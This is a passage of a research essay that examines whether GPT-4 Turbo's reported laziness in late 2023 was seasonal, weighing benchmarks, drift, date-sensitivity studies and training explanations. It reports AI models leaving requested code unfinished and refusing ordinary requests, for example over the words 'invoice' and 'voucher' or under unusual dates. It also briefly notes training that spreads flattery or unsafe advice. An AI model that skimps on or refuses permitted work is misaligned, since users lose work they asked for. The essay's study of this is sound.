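| GPT-4, June 2023 | 59% (72% was the maximum possible) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 61% in the December article, 50.6% on the leaderboard |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 34.1% |

The November model completed about 54 of the 89 tasks in one run and about 45 in the other. With only 89 tasks, chance could easily produce that gap, and Gauthier may also have changed aider between the runs. The January model completed 30. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between 45 and 30 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Formatting mistakes don't explain it either, because the January model followed the edit format 47% of the time, compared with 39% for the November model.

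In aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024), Gauthier called OpenAI's April version the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin", although it is level with the January version on his leaderboard. He kept the November model as aider's default because he considered it by far the best of the GPT-4 models at coding.

These results are hard to explain if the date was the main cause. If aider's prompts contained no date, GPT-4 Turbo left code unfinished without one. If they contained the current date, the model Gauthier tested in December still did better than the ones he tested in January and April. The comparison is between different versions, so it can't rule out a small date effect in the November model, but it shows that GPT-4 Turbo was also lazy outside the holidays.

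Users also complained after the update. One wrote on the forum of the code editor Cursor that people across social media were calling the Turbo models lazy. But the thread, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, began as a response to Gauthier's test, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Drift in a hosted service

A model used over the internet can behave differently after its provider replaces the weights with a newer version, rewrites the system prompt, alters the settings for choosing tokens, or moves the model to different machines and software. Researchers call this change drift. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains that even a developer's attempts to improve a model can have unintended effects. Drift should produce changes on the days when the provider alters something, with no particular link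 to the calendar.

The best-known study of drift appeared months before the winter-break hypothesis. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 through the API. One task was to decide whether a number was prime, with a prompt telling the model to think step by step. In the revised version of the study, which used 500 prime and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version answered only yes or no, without the requested steps.

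In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested only primes, and accuracy fell from about 97% to under 3%. Nagpaul was still quoting these figures in February 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score on such a test. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They thought the model's behaviour had changed but saw no evidence that it had lost a capability. The March version had little ability to identify primes to begin with, because it listed the possible divisors without checking them.

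The results are less contradictory than they seem, because the two tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version could recognise many of these easy cases and still fail on the hard ones. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer without steps, the March version scored only 59.6%, compared with 51.0% for the June version. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from a behaviour, writing out the steps.

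GPT-4 Turbo's score on Gauthier's test tripled when he changed the edit format, so it was capable of writing much of the code that it had been leaving out. The prime-number study also shows that a new version of a model can give much shorter answers without a seasonal cause. Answer length fell from 638 characters to 4, a far larger change than the 5% difference in Lynch's test.

If OpenAI's statement about updates was accurate, changes to the weights can't explain a decline after 11 November, but a new system prompt or a change in how OpenAI ran the model could. Semafor pointed out in November that OpenAI had a financial reason to prefer short answers. ChatGPT had cost an estimated $700,000 a day to run even before GPT-4, and the company had just paused new subscriptions for lack of capacity. Semafor found no evidence that OpenAI had made the model lazy on purpose. The motive is also weaker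 for the API, where customers pay for every output token, but Gauthier measured laziness there too.

### Time of day and the date in the prompt

A model's performance could also vary with when people use it, even if the provider makes no lasting change. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) describes the physics experiment mentioned earlier, in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 answered a question about batteries and bulbs every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 out of 1.

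Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular cycles of different lengths. They attributed 20.3% of the variation in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles. Together, these cycles moved the score by 0.139 from lowest to highest, about 14% of the scale. They suggested that heavy traffic might lead providers to use cheaper, less accurate methods of running a model, but they didn't test this.

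The evidence for the cycles is weaker than these figures suggest. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies and applied a 5% significance threshold to each one separately, so about four should have passed by chance, and six did. Random variation between answers could also account for nearly all the movement in the averages. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068, even if the time made no difference. The study's figures imply a variance of about 0.0069.

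Even if the cycles are real, they are not evidence that models respond to dates. Tschisgale and Wulff varied when they queried the model and used a system prompt with no date in it, while Lynch varied the month written in the prompt.

ChatGPT inserts the current date into the prompt, so a user who got worse answers in December could not tell whether that date, the traffic on OpenAI's servers or something else was responsible. Traffic probably would not explain worse answers over Christmas. If people use chatbots most during working hours, as earlier research cited by Tschisgale and Wulff found, the load should fall then and the answers should improve.

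### What users noticed

Complaints can increase while a model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model leaves 2% of ordinary coding requests unfinished, roughly the rate Gauthier saw on his small exercises, and 100,000 people make five requests each in a day. About 9,600 people will get at least one unfinished answer, and nearly 400 will get two or more. Someone who got two or more could reasonably conclude that the model had got worse that day, and a few dozen screenshots would be enough for a news story.

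Publicity then changes what people look for. A programmer who would once have filled in a placeholder and moved on may now see it as the laziness others are discussing and post about it. If this were the whole explanation, complaints would follow the news coverage, but the number of unfinished answers would stay the same.

People had a similar argument about GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. Willison (2023) doubted that the model was getting worse and thought it more likely that users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He also criticised OpenAI for its lack of release notes, which made it hard for outsiders to check. Narayanan and Kapoor said a similar explanation was the most popular among sceptics, but added that a change in behaviour can feel like a loss of ability to someone whose usual prompts stop working.

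More people were also using the new model. By 25 January, more than 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Embeddings*. If ChatGPT users moved to it over the same weeks, more of them would have noticed its short answers each day, and complaints could have risen even though OpenAI, as it said, had not changed the model.

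Perception alone is unlikely to fully explain the laziness, because Gauthier's automatic check found missing code regardless of anyone's expectations. But his test can't show how much the rate of unfinished answers rose when GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4.

### Unfinished answers in later models

Later models also sometimes give incomplete answers. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model three kinds of request: a multi-part question about quantum mechanics, a list of problems in AI alignment, and an essay of a set length. The prompts they describe don't mention a date or season.

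Every answer in Ma and Liu's results left something out. GPT-4o listed five items when the prompt asked for at least eight, and wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. DeepSeek's model wrote 130 words for the same essay. When Ma and Liu added an instruction to be as detailed as possible and made the choice of tokens more random, GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words, so it could write at the requested length. The same changes made its list slightly shorter.

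The study is very small. Its results table has five rows, each apparently based on one answer in each mode, and it tested only two models, which can't represent all the others. It gives no reliable estimate of how often models leave work unfinished. It also can't rule out an additional effect of the date, because Ma and Liu didn't vary the date.

Ma and Liu suggest that the cause may be reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. If raters mark down long-winded answers, the model may learn to stop early even when a user asks for more. Ma and Liu didn't test this idea, but training of this kind would affect answers all year round.

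## Does the date in the prompt change what current models do?

Changing only the date in a prompt affects what current models write and which test questions they get right, but nobody has found that they do worse in December. Two research groups measured the effect in 2026 on 13 open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Neither group reported whether answers to coding requests get shorter towards the end of the year.

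### A year of dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models the same test questions with a different day of 2024 after the words "Current date:" in the system prompt each time. The questions had nothing to do with the date. The researchers had one of the models, GPT-OSS 120B, look for questions whose answers depended on the time, and it flagged none.

In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer, so chance played no part. The model wrote out a solution only in the maths and programming tests, where the researchers checked the final number or ran the code. The table shows the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates, in percentage points.

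| Test | Average gap | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 7.8 | 3.0 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 4.8 | 1.8 | 7.3 |

Scores for translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech also varied, with average gaps of 1.5 to 1.9 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a translation matches a human one.

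The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates is much larger than the usual difference between two dates picked at random. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged about 67% on MMLU across the year, with a standard deviation of 0.78% of that average, or about 0.5 points. Two random dates would therefore typically differ by about 0.6 points, while the best and worst dates differed by 2.1 points.

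The tests also probably used only about 285 MMLU questions and 132 GSM8K questions, although the paper lists 14,042 and 1,319. Seven of the nine MMLU gaps match multiples of 1/285, and eight of the nine GSM8K gaps match multiples of 1/132. With samples that small, the typical difference of 0.6 points would be less than two questions, and the largest gap in the table would be about 19 questions.

Ordinary randomness could explain much of the gap in maths and programming. The models picked tokens partly at random in those tests, but the researchers fixed the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so repeating a run with the same date gave the same answers. Changing the date can shift the probabilities slightly and change one token, and the rest of the answer is then close to a fresh random draw. Suppose a model always gets the same result on 112 of 132 questions and has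 an even chance on the other 20, whatever the date. Over 366 such runs, its best and worst scores would be about 13 questions apart, or 10 percentage points. The actual GSM8K gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 9.85 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues concluded that a model is more sensitive to the date when it writes a longer answer. They may be right, but scores for longer answers might also vary more between runs even when the date stays the same. They didn't report how much the scores varied when they kept the date and changed the seed, so their figures can't show which explanation is correct.

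The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness. The model was unsure of most of the answers that changed with the date. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% on questions it answered the same way all year, and 42% on questions where its choice depended on the date. The date also changed the order of models with similar scores. Qwen3-Next ranked first on MMLU with the date 26 June in the prompt, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked first with 27 June. With no date in the prompt, their scores were 0.7 points apart.

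### Dates and other small changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared changing the date with making other small changes to the test, using Llama 3.1 8B and MMLU. Each figure below is the standard deviation of the score as a percentage of the average score.

| What changed | Variation in the score |
|---|---|
| The date (every day of 2024) | 0.78% |
| The wording of the system prompt (six versions) | 0.78% |
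| The order of the answer options | 0.75% |
| The number of requests the computer handled together | 0.61% |
| The precision of the arithmetic | 0.52% |
| The type of graphics processor | 0.48% |

The date mattered about as much as the choice between "You are a helpful assistant." and another harmless opening. Changing the user's location in the prompt shifted scores by a similar amount. The researchers also ran all nine models on the three multiple-choice tests with no date, and every score fell within the range they had found for dates in 2024, so including a date didn't make the models generally better or worse.

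Their table provides the kind of comparison Lynch lacked when he tested one May prompt against one December prompt. It shows that a date can change a result without the model responding to what the date means. But the table measures accuracy, and nobody has published the same comparison for answer length.

### GPT-5.1 in December 2025

The researchers couldn't choose the date for GPT-5.1, because OpenAI's servers insert the real one, so they ran the multiple-choice tests on seven consecutive days, from 3 to 9 December 2025, with an empty system prompt. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most likely token, and switched off its reasoning. They ran each test twice a day and got identical scores, but GPQA scores varied from day to day by up to 4%, or about eight of the test's 198 questions.

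The date is the most likely cause, though day-to-day changes in OpenAI's service could produce the same results. Tschisgale and Wulff reported that GPT-4o's scores varied with the time of the query even though their prompt contained no date. The GPT-5.1 runs also can't show whether the model does worse in December than in other months, because all seven days were in December.

### Looking for a season

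Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for a pattern in which dates helped and which hurt. They calculated the correlation between the date and the score for each of the 27 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice test. The median correlation was 0.02, on a scale where 1 means that the score rose steadily through the year and −1 means that it fell steadily.

They also checked whether different models scored well or badly on the same dates. Two models were both above or both below their own yearly averages on 51% of dates, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was the same when they compared one model's results on two different tests. They concluded from these results that the date acts as noise.

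This is good evidence against a large decline in accuracy shared by many models. It is weaker evidence against a dip in December alone, because a correlation over the whole year is not sensitive to one bad month. Even if a model's 31 worst dates were all in December, the correlation would be only about −0.23. If every model scored below its average on every December date and varied at random for the rest of the year, two models would agree on about 54% of dates. The observed 51% makes such a strong common dip unlikely, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

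Some of the 27 combinations did have a trend. Their correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, and values beyond ±0.2 would be very rare if the effects of different dates were unrelated. Nearby dates probably sometimes have similar effects, perhaps because they share a month. A model could then do slightly worse throughout one month for no seasonal reason, and comparing that month with another would show a real difference.

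The bigger limitation for the winter-break hypothesis is that the researchers looked for a pattern only in the multiple-choice tests, where a model picks one of four letters and can't leave its work unfinished. HumanEval would have been more relevant, because an unfinished function fails its tests, but for HumanEval they reported only the gap between the best and worst dates, without identifying those dates.

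### Why answers change more than scores

Zahran and colleagues looked at the results for each question, which an average score hides. They tested six open models on HumanEval, GSM8K, four subjects from MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows exact instructions such as avoiding commas. They used 96 questions from each test and always had the model choose the most likely token. Repeating a run with the same date produced identical answers, so any difference between two dates came from the date.

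The main measure was churn, the share of questions that switch between correct and incorrect when only the date changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under Monday's date and gets 70 right. Under Tuesday's date, it gets four of those 70 wrong and three of the other 30 right. Its score falls only from 70 to 69, but seven questions have switched, so the churn is 7%.

The researchers chose nine dates between 2024 and 2026 and compared every pair. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the median churn, or share of questions that switched between right and wrong, was 6.6%, but the median change in score was only 2.3 points. That is close to what one would expect if switches were equally likely in either direction. On a test of 96 questions, 6.6% is about six questions, and six such switches would move the score up or down by about two points on average.

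The same calculation works for a more extreme case. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, switched on 20.5% of the HumanEval problems, or about 20 of them. Twenty coin tosses would change the score by 3.7 points on average, and the actual change was 3.5.

The churn was nearly as high between consecutive days, with a median of 4.3%. Changing the batch size, which is the number of requests the computer processes together, produced 4.2% churn with the date unchanged. The table gives each model's average over the four tests. The last column shows the average change in answer length between two of the nine dates.

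| Model | Churn, any two dates | Churn, one day apart | Churn, new batch size | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 12% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 27% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 11% |
| Mistral-24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 17% |

In the last four models, moving the date by one day had about as much effect as moving it by months or years. If a model were responding to the season, its answers under 10 February and 11 February should be almost the same, so something else must cause most of the churn in these models. In the two Llama models, a one-day change switched about half as many questions as a larger change did, which suggests that the month matters more for them.

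The researchers found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for any date they scored from 2024 to 2026, compared with each model's baseline date in June or July 2026. With 96 questions per test, they could easily have missed a loss of a few points. When they searched for the most disruptive dates in any year, they found some far outside this period that lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 36.5 points, mostly because the models refused to answer.

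### Did the answers get shorter?

The changes in length, from 5% for Mistral to 27% for SmolLM3, aren't evidence for Lynch's 4.9% because they don't show whether any date made answers shorter overall. Zahran and colleagues took the difference in word count between two answers to the same question, ignored its direction, and divided it by the average of the two counts. If one answer grows from 90 words to 110 and another shrinks from 110 to 90, each counts as a 20% change, although the average length is still 100.

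These results make it quite plausible that Lynch's difference, on his single task, was an arbitrary effect of the date. Lynch averaged 477 answers for each month, which would have removed much of the variation included in the figures of 5% to 27%, but we don't know how much would remain.

Some of the changes affected more than the wording. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, compare pairs of IFEval answers written under different dates, without telling it which date went with which answer. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a win counted only if both judgements agreed. Where the answers differed, it picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote them. In 12 trials with two identical answers, it never picked a winner.

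### January in Llama-3.2-3B

The nearest thing to a winter effect in either study is in an appendix by Zahran and colleagues on which part of the date matters. They ran the models with all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 and measured how far each date moved the token probabilities from those under the baseline date. (The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.)

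For Llama-3.2-3B, January dates moved the probabilities 5.0 times as far as the median date did, December dates 2.1 times as far, and July dates half as far. But the baseline was 14 July, and January is the month farthest from July. With a January baseline, July might have looked like the unusual month. The model's chat template also gives December 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, and a date close to the cutoff might have an unusual effect. The researchers wrote that they couldn't separate these explanations without a second baseline.

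The measure also doesn't distinguish shifts towards longer answers from shifts towards shorter ones, or towards different answers of the same length. To find out whether the large shifts did any harm, Zahran and colleagues scored the six dates with the largest shifts for each combination of model and test. For the two Llama models, 40 of these 48 dates were in the middle of December or January.

Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.2 points lower on MMLU when the prompt gave the date as 15 December 2024 than it did under the baseline date (p = 0.11). It got eight questions wrong that it had previously got right, and two right that it had previously got wrong. This was the worst result among six dates that the researchers had picked because they shifted the output so much. On HumanEval, the test closest to the complaints of 2023, all six dates raised the model's score, with the smallest gain, one problem,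 under 18 December.

The other models didn't share this pattern. For Mistral and gpt-oss, the year mattered more than the month, and dates in 2024 had the largest effects. For SmolLM3, no part of the date stood out. All these models learn from large amounts of human text, so if they had learned from it that December is a time to slow down, we would expect at least some similarity between them.

### What this means for the 2023 claim

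Every open model tested in the two studies responded to the date, so GPT-4 Turbo probably did too. Its answers under a December date probably differed in some way from its answers under a May date, as the winter-break hypothesis requires. But the studies give no reason to think that the difference was seasonal, and the changes in behaviour they found were much smaller than those the complaints described.

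An older experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model closer in age to GPT-4 Turbo. Schultz (2024), in *Profanity Patterns*, a post on the blog of the AI security company SplxAI, tested whether the date affected how often the model refused a request. He asked it to type a swear word eight times, because he had found that it complied about half the time. He ran 100 tries for each of seven consecutive dates in July 2024, and the compliance rate ranged from about 30% to 90%, depending on the date. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 points between the highest and lowest of seven such rates.

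So an OpenAI model of that period could respond strongly to the date, but its responses differed hugely even between dates in the same week of July. Schultz then ran the request 100 times for each day of 2023, 2024 and 2025. He reported that the model was most reluctant in October and most willing in January and March, which doesn't look like a winter break. He had smoothed the results with a 15-day average, which can make random variation look like waves. He had also chosen a request that would be as sensitive as possible to small influences. In the later study by Zahran and colleagues, no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often any of the six models refused harmless requests.

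Apart from the small tests of 2023, no published study seems to have tested whether models write shorter or less complete code when told it is December. The data may already exist. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had nine models write HumanEval's 164 functions with each date of 2024 in the prompt, about 540,000 programs in total. If they kept the programs, they could count the characters and passed tests for each month in an afternoon. The result would be informative but not decisive, because the functions are short and the prompt asked for complete ones, while people complained about long and tedious jobs.

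### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would need several days from each of the twelve months, because Schultz's results show that a single date can't represent its month. The dates should also come from at least two years, so that December isn't always further than May from the end of the model's training data. Each month should be compared with all the others, because using only July as a baseline would repeat the problem with Llama's January.

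Each date should appear in several formats, such as "2024-12-10", "10 Dec 2024" and the date written out in words. If a model has learned something about December, the effect should appear in every format, so an effect that appears in only one is more likely to come from the particular tokens. When Schultz changed the date in his prompt from digits to words, the pattern of refusals over the year changed a lot. In another of his tests, where the model played a salesman and chose a discount, the two formats gave similar patterns.

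The experiment also needs prompts with no date, and prompts with an irrelevant line in place of the date, such as a ticket number, because adding any line might change the answers. *Don't Tell AI What Time It Is*, an article on a personal website, describes a test of 10,000 requests using 20 short questions, each with one correct answer. Most requests included a line with the time of day, which made the answers wordier whatever the hour. When asked how many times the letter "e" appears in "nevertheless", the model replied "4" without the line and in a full sentence with it. Only the bare number was scored as correct, so measured accuracy fell by about 10% with the line, but differed by only about 3% between hours. The figures are rough because there were so few questions, but someone who compared only "2 PM" with no time might have concluded that the model was worse in the afternoon.

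The researchers should use a few hundred long programming tasks with tedious parts. For each answer, they would record the length of the code and of the surrounding text, and note whether each got longer or shorter. They would also run the program and count placeholders, missing parts and refusals. Ma and Liu counted an answer as lazy only if it was much shorter than the prompt had asked for and also missed at least one stated requirement. That rule would help here because a concise but complete program would pass.

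Suppose a study used 200 tasks and, for each month, two days in each of two years, with each date written in three formats. That makes 144 date lines and 28,800 completions, 2,400 of them dated December. If the lengths varied as much as Lynch's did, about 15% around the average for a task, the 95% confidence interval for the December difference would be roughly ±0.6%. Arbitrary effects of individual dates would widen it somewhat. At GPT-4 Turbo's old price and about 1,000 tokens per answer, the output would cost around $860.

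The most useful comparison would be a second set of the same size, with 144 irrelevant lines instead of dates, though it would double the cost. The researchers could repeatedly pick 12 of these lines at random and calculate how far the average answer length for those 12 differed from the average for the rest. If the 12 December lines differed from the other dates no more than these random groups usually differ from the rest, there would be no reason to suspect a seasonal effect.

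Open models are the best place to start, because researchers can control the date and everything else about how the models run. They have to set the date themselves, since Zahran and colleagues found that none of the eleven widely used evaluation programs they checked fixes it by default. With a hosted model, researchers should also send the requests in random order, so that drift in the model's behavior isn't mistaken for an effect of the date.

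Researchers testing for a date effect should also decide in advance how small a difference would count as none. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of whether giving a model a persona changes the code it writes, did this with an equivalence test. The rule, announced before data collection, was to accept "no difference" only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay within 0.3 standard deviations of zero. None of the intervals for code correctness fit within those limits (one ran from −0.66 to 0.10), so the study reported that result as inconclusive.

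Limits of 0.3 standard deviations would be too wide for the winter-break question, since Lynch's effect was about 0.34 and could have been as small as 0.21. A limit of 2% of the answer's length, or about 0.13 standard deviations, would be narrow enough to exclude his result, and an experiment with 28,800 completions could probably meet it.

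## How could a model acquire a seasonal habit that nobody trained into it?

A model could acquire a seasonal habit by imitating text that people wrote in December, by learning an accidental link between dates and short answers during its training as an assistant, or by using the date to infer what situation it is in. It could also write less when told it is December without having any seasonal habit, because almost any change to a prompt changes the output. The evidence favours this last explanation for Lynch's result. An accidental link is the hardest alternative to rule out because models have been shown to learn such links, though the documented examples don't involve months.

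### Imitating December text

Swoopskee's version of the hypothesis relies on imitation. If documents dated December contain less work, a model that predicts text well should write less after a December date. For this to explain Lynch's result, four things have to be true:

1. What people write in December is shorter or less complete.
2. The date often appears close enough to the writing for a model to connect them.
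3. The connection survives training as an assistant.
4. A date in a system prompt is enough to activate it.

A model could learn to write shorter answers in December only from people who kept working that month but put less into each program or forum answer. People taking time off wouldn't teach it the habit, because a programmer on holiday writes no code for it to learn from. The relevant statistic is therefore the average length and completeness of programs dated December, not their number. If a model imitated people accurately, those programs would have to be about 5% shorter to explain the difference Lynch found.

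Out-of-office messages link December directly with postponed work, but a model that imitated one would tell the user to wait until January. Users instead complained about placeholders and templates.

Text changes with the seasons enough for a model to pick up the pattern. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) trained 58 copies of T5-small, a small language model from Google, each on news articles from a single month between 2012 and 2016. They then measured every copy's perplexity on every month's articles, for a total of 3,364 tests. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better.

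Each copy did best on the month it was trained on, but it also tended to do slightly better on the same calendar month in other years. Relative to each test month's average, perplexity was 0.73 points lower on the same calendar month in a different year than on a different calendar month in a different year. On the exact month a copy was trained on, the advantage was 5.13 points, seven times as large.

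This small seasonal pattern could come entirely from subject matter, since December news has more stories about Christmas shopping and winter weather. Nylund and colleagues didn't measure the length of any text or the effort behind it. They also trained a separate copy of the model for each month, while the winter-break hypothesis requires a single model that changes its behaviour when the date in the prompt changes.

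A model can learn to connect dates with a way of writing, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was") with that of a present or future one ("is", "will"). As the year in the opening got later, the models switched from favoring the past tense to favoring the present or future. In 13 models without assistant training, the switch came on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

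Nobody had to teach the models the link between years and verbs on purpose, because it is common in ordinary text. In OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public, the year at which the verbs switched moved later by two years when the developers began training on a second set of text. Simple counts of years and verbs in the two sets shifted in the same direction. The link also remained after assistant training.

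So ordinary text can give a model a lasting date-linked behaviour, but verb tense is close to a best case. A great many sentences connect years with tenses, and nothing in assistant training discourages the connection. Developers do, however, deliberately change the length of a model's answers.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether a date in the system prompt would activate such a habit. Van Adrichem and colleagues took a version of OLMo 2 that had learned to use a system prompt stating the current year, and tested it with 351 years. When asked for the current year, the model gave the right one 94.6% of the time, but its switch between tenses moved to the right year only 1.7% of the time. With 1988 in the system prompt, for example, it gave the year as 1988 but still switched tenses at 2022. In nine newer models from Google and Alibaba, the switch moved to the right year in at most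 53.3% of cases.

A model can therefore use the date line to answer a question about the date without the line affecting most of what the model learned from dated text. So a December date in the prompt doesn't necessarily make a model write the way people write in December. This doesn't rule out imitation in Lynch's test, because the year in the tense experiment's system prompt competed with another year in the sentence, while Lynch's programming request presumably contained no competing date.

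Imitation predicts some things that the other explanations don't. Models that learned from similar text should have similar slow periods, but the 2026 date studies found no shared pattern in accuracy. The effect should also follow other holidays, with shorter answers in French in August and in Chinese around the Lunar New Year. The Lunar New Year would be an especially good test because its date moves between January and February, and a quirk in how a model handles the word "January" wouldn't move with it.

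### An accident of assistant training

A model could also pick up a seasonal habit when it is trained as an assistant on example conversations and people's ratings of answers. Suppose a company has writers produce the examples and puts the date of writing in each system prompt. In December the writers hurry to finish before the holidays and write shorter answers. The model then learns to associate December dates with short answers. Raters who were in a hurry and preferred short answers could have the same effect.

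This scenario is conjecture. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so people outside the company can't check whether the examples had dates in them. The company released the model in early November 2023, so any examples actually written in December would have been from 2022 or earlier. The model would have had to apply what it learned from them to December 2023.

For the model to learn to use the date, similar questions would also need to have gotten shorter answers in December than in other months. If December's answers were shorter only because the questions were easier, the model could predict their length from the questions, and the date wouldn't improve the prediction.

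Models do sometimes learn habits that nobody intended to teach. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble assistant training from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each dataset also has incidental features, and the model can learn to treat those as cues for the behaviour. For instance, if the programming examples all happen to use formal language, the model may start writing code whenever a user writes formally.

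The failures they found are strange. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When given a list of "if" sentences about what to do in different weather, GPT-5.1 responded with Python code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary function for a website, apparently because the request contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

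Murray and colleagues found these cases with a program that searches for failures, so their results don't show how often the failures occur in ordinary use. To check that the failures didn't depend on one exact wording, they took the 45 worst prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was still in the tens of percent for most of the behaviours. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, the researchers could often trace a failure to a specific pattern in the training examples.

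These cases involve vocabulary and phrasing, but dates in assistant training can affect a model too. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in OLMo 2's assistant training data by adding a fixed amount to every number from 1000 to 9999. They tried eight different amounts, and each time the year the model gave as the current one moved by the amount added, to within a year. This shows that models absorb the dates in their examples, though learning what year it is differs greatly from writing shorter programs in a particular month.

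If GPT-4 Turbo had learned an accidental link between December and shorter answers, the effect should have persisted when the date format changed, as the failures in the other models persisted after rewording. The link would have depended on OpenAI's working calendar and not necessarily on the holidays, so the month with shorter answers could as easily have been March. Other companies' models would have had a different month or none, and OpenAI's could have changed with the next version. The lack of a shared pattern across models is therefore not evidence against this explanation.

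### The date as a sign of the situation

A model may use a date to infer what kind of scene a text belongs to, and change its whole manner to fit. Given a date just before Christmas, it might answer like an employee who wants to go home because the office is about to close. If so, more than the length should change. The answers might also mention the holidays, have a different tone or offer to finish the job next week.

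Training a model further on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how undesirable behaviour, such as unsafe advice or excessive flattery, spreads this way. Researchers often describe this as a change of persona, meaning a pattern of behaviour that fits one personality across many tasks. The spread was quite predictable from how strongly the model had learned the behaviour in the original subject. Adjusting the usual training settings generally couldn't reduce the spread without also weakening what the model learned in that subject.

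A period of history can also serve as a persona. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests whether a model behaves like someone living in the nineteenth century. Many of the test's 81 questions are about the year or the era, but one is about where a seriously ill person should go. A model with this persona should get more than the year wrong. It might, for example, refer to telegraphs and horse-drawn carriages as current technology.

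A month is a much weaker cue than a century, because people in May and December use the same technology and language. These personas also come from extra training, while the winter-break hypothesis requires the date in the prompt to have this effect without it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Zahran and colleagues, who searched for dates that disrupt a model's performance. When the prompt gave a date in 1941, Llama-3.2-3B scored 18.8 points lower on MMLU, mostly because it refused to answer. The model's template placed that date directly below its knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so the current date appeared to be earlier than the cutoff. When the researchers changed the cutoff to 1900, which put 1941 after it, the loss disappeared.

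That looks like a response to what the date means, but other results complicate that explanation. The researchers also tried a cutoff in the year 3000. The date still came before the cutoff, but the loss fell to 7.3 points. When they examined 25 refusals by this model under two other dates from 1963, only six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. The larger Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points under 17 January 3846 but gained a point under 14 July of the same year. If the model were responding to an impossible year, both dates should have lowered its score.

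There are also anecdotes, such as the Andon Labs simulation in which gpt-5-mini received two conflicting dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as examples of models refusing too much because they misjudged where their training data ended. These cases show that a date can affect how a model interprets a request. But they are single conversations, and the trouble came from a date that conflicted with something else, which an ordinary December date doesn't do.

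A researcher could easily test this explanation by replacing the date in the system prompt with a sentence saying that the office closes for the holidays this afternoon. If that sentence didn't make a model's programs shorter, a December date alone would be unlikely to shorten them by suggesting the same scene.

### Any change of wording

A December date could shorten answers even if the month's meaning had no effect. Any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and one different token can change the rest of the answer.

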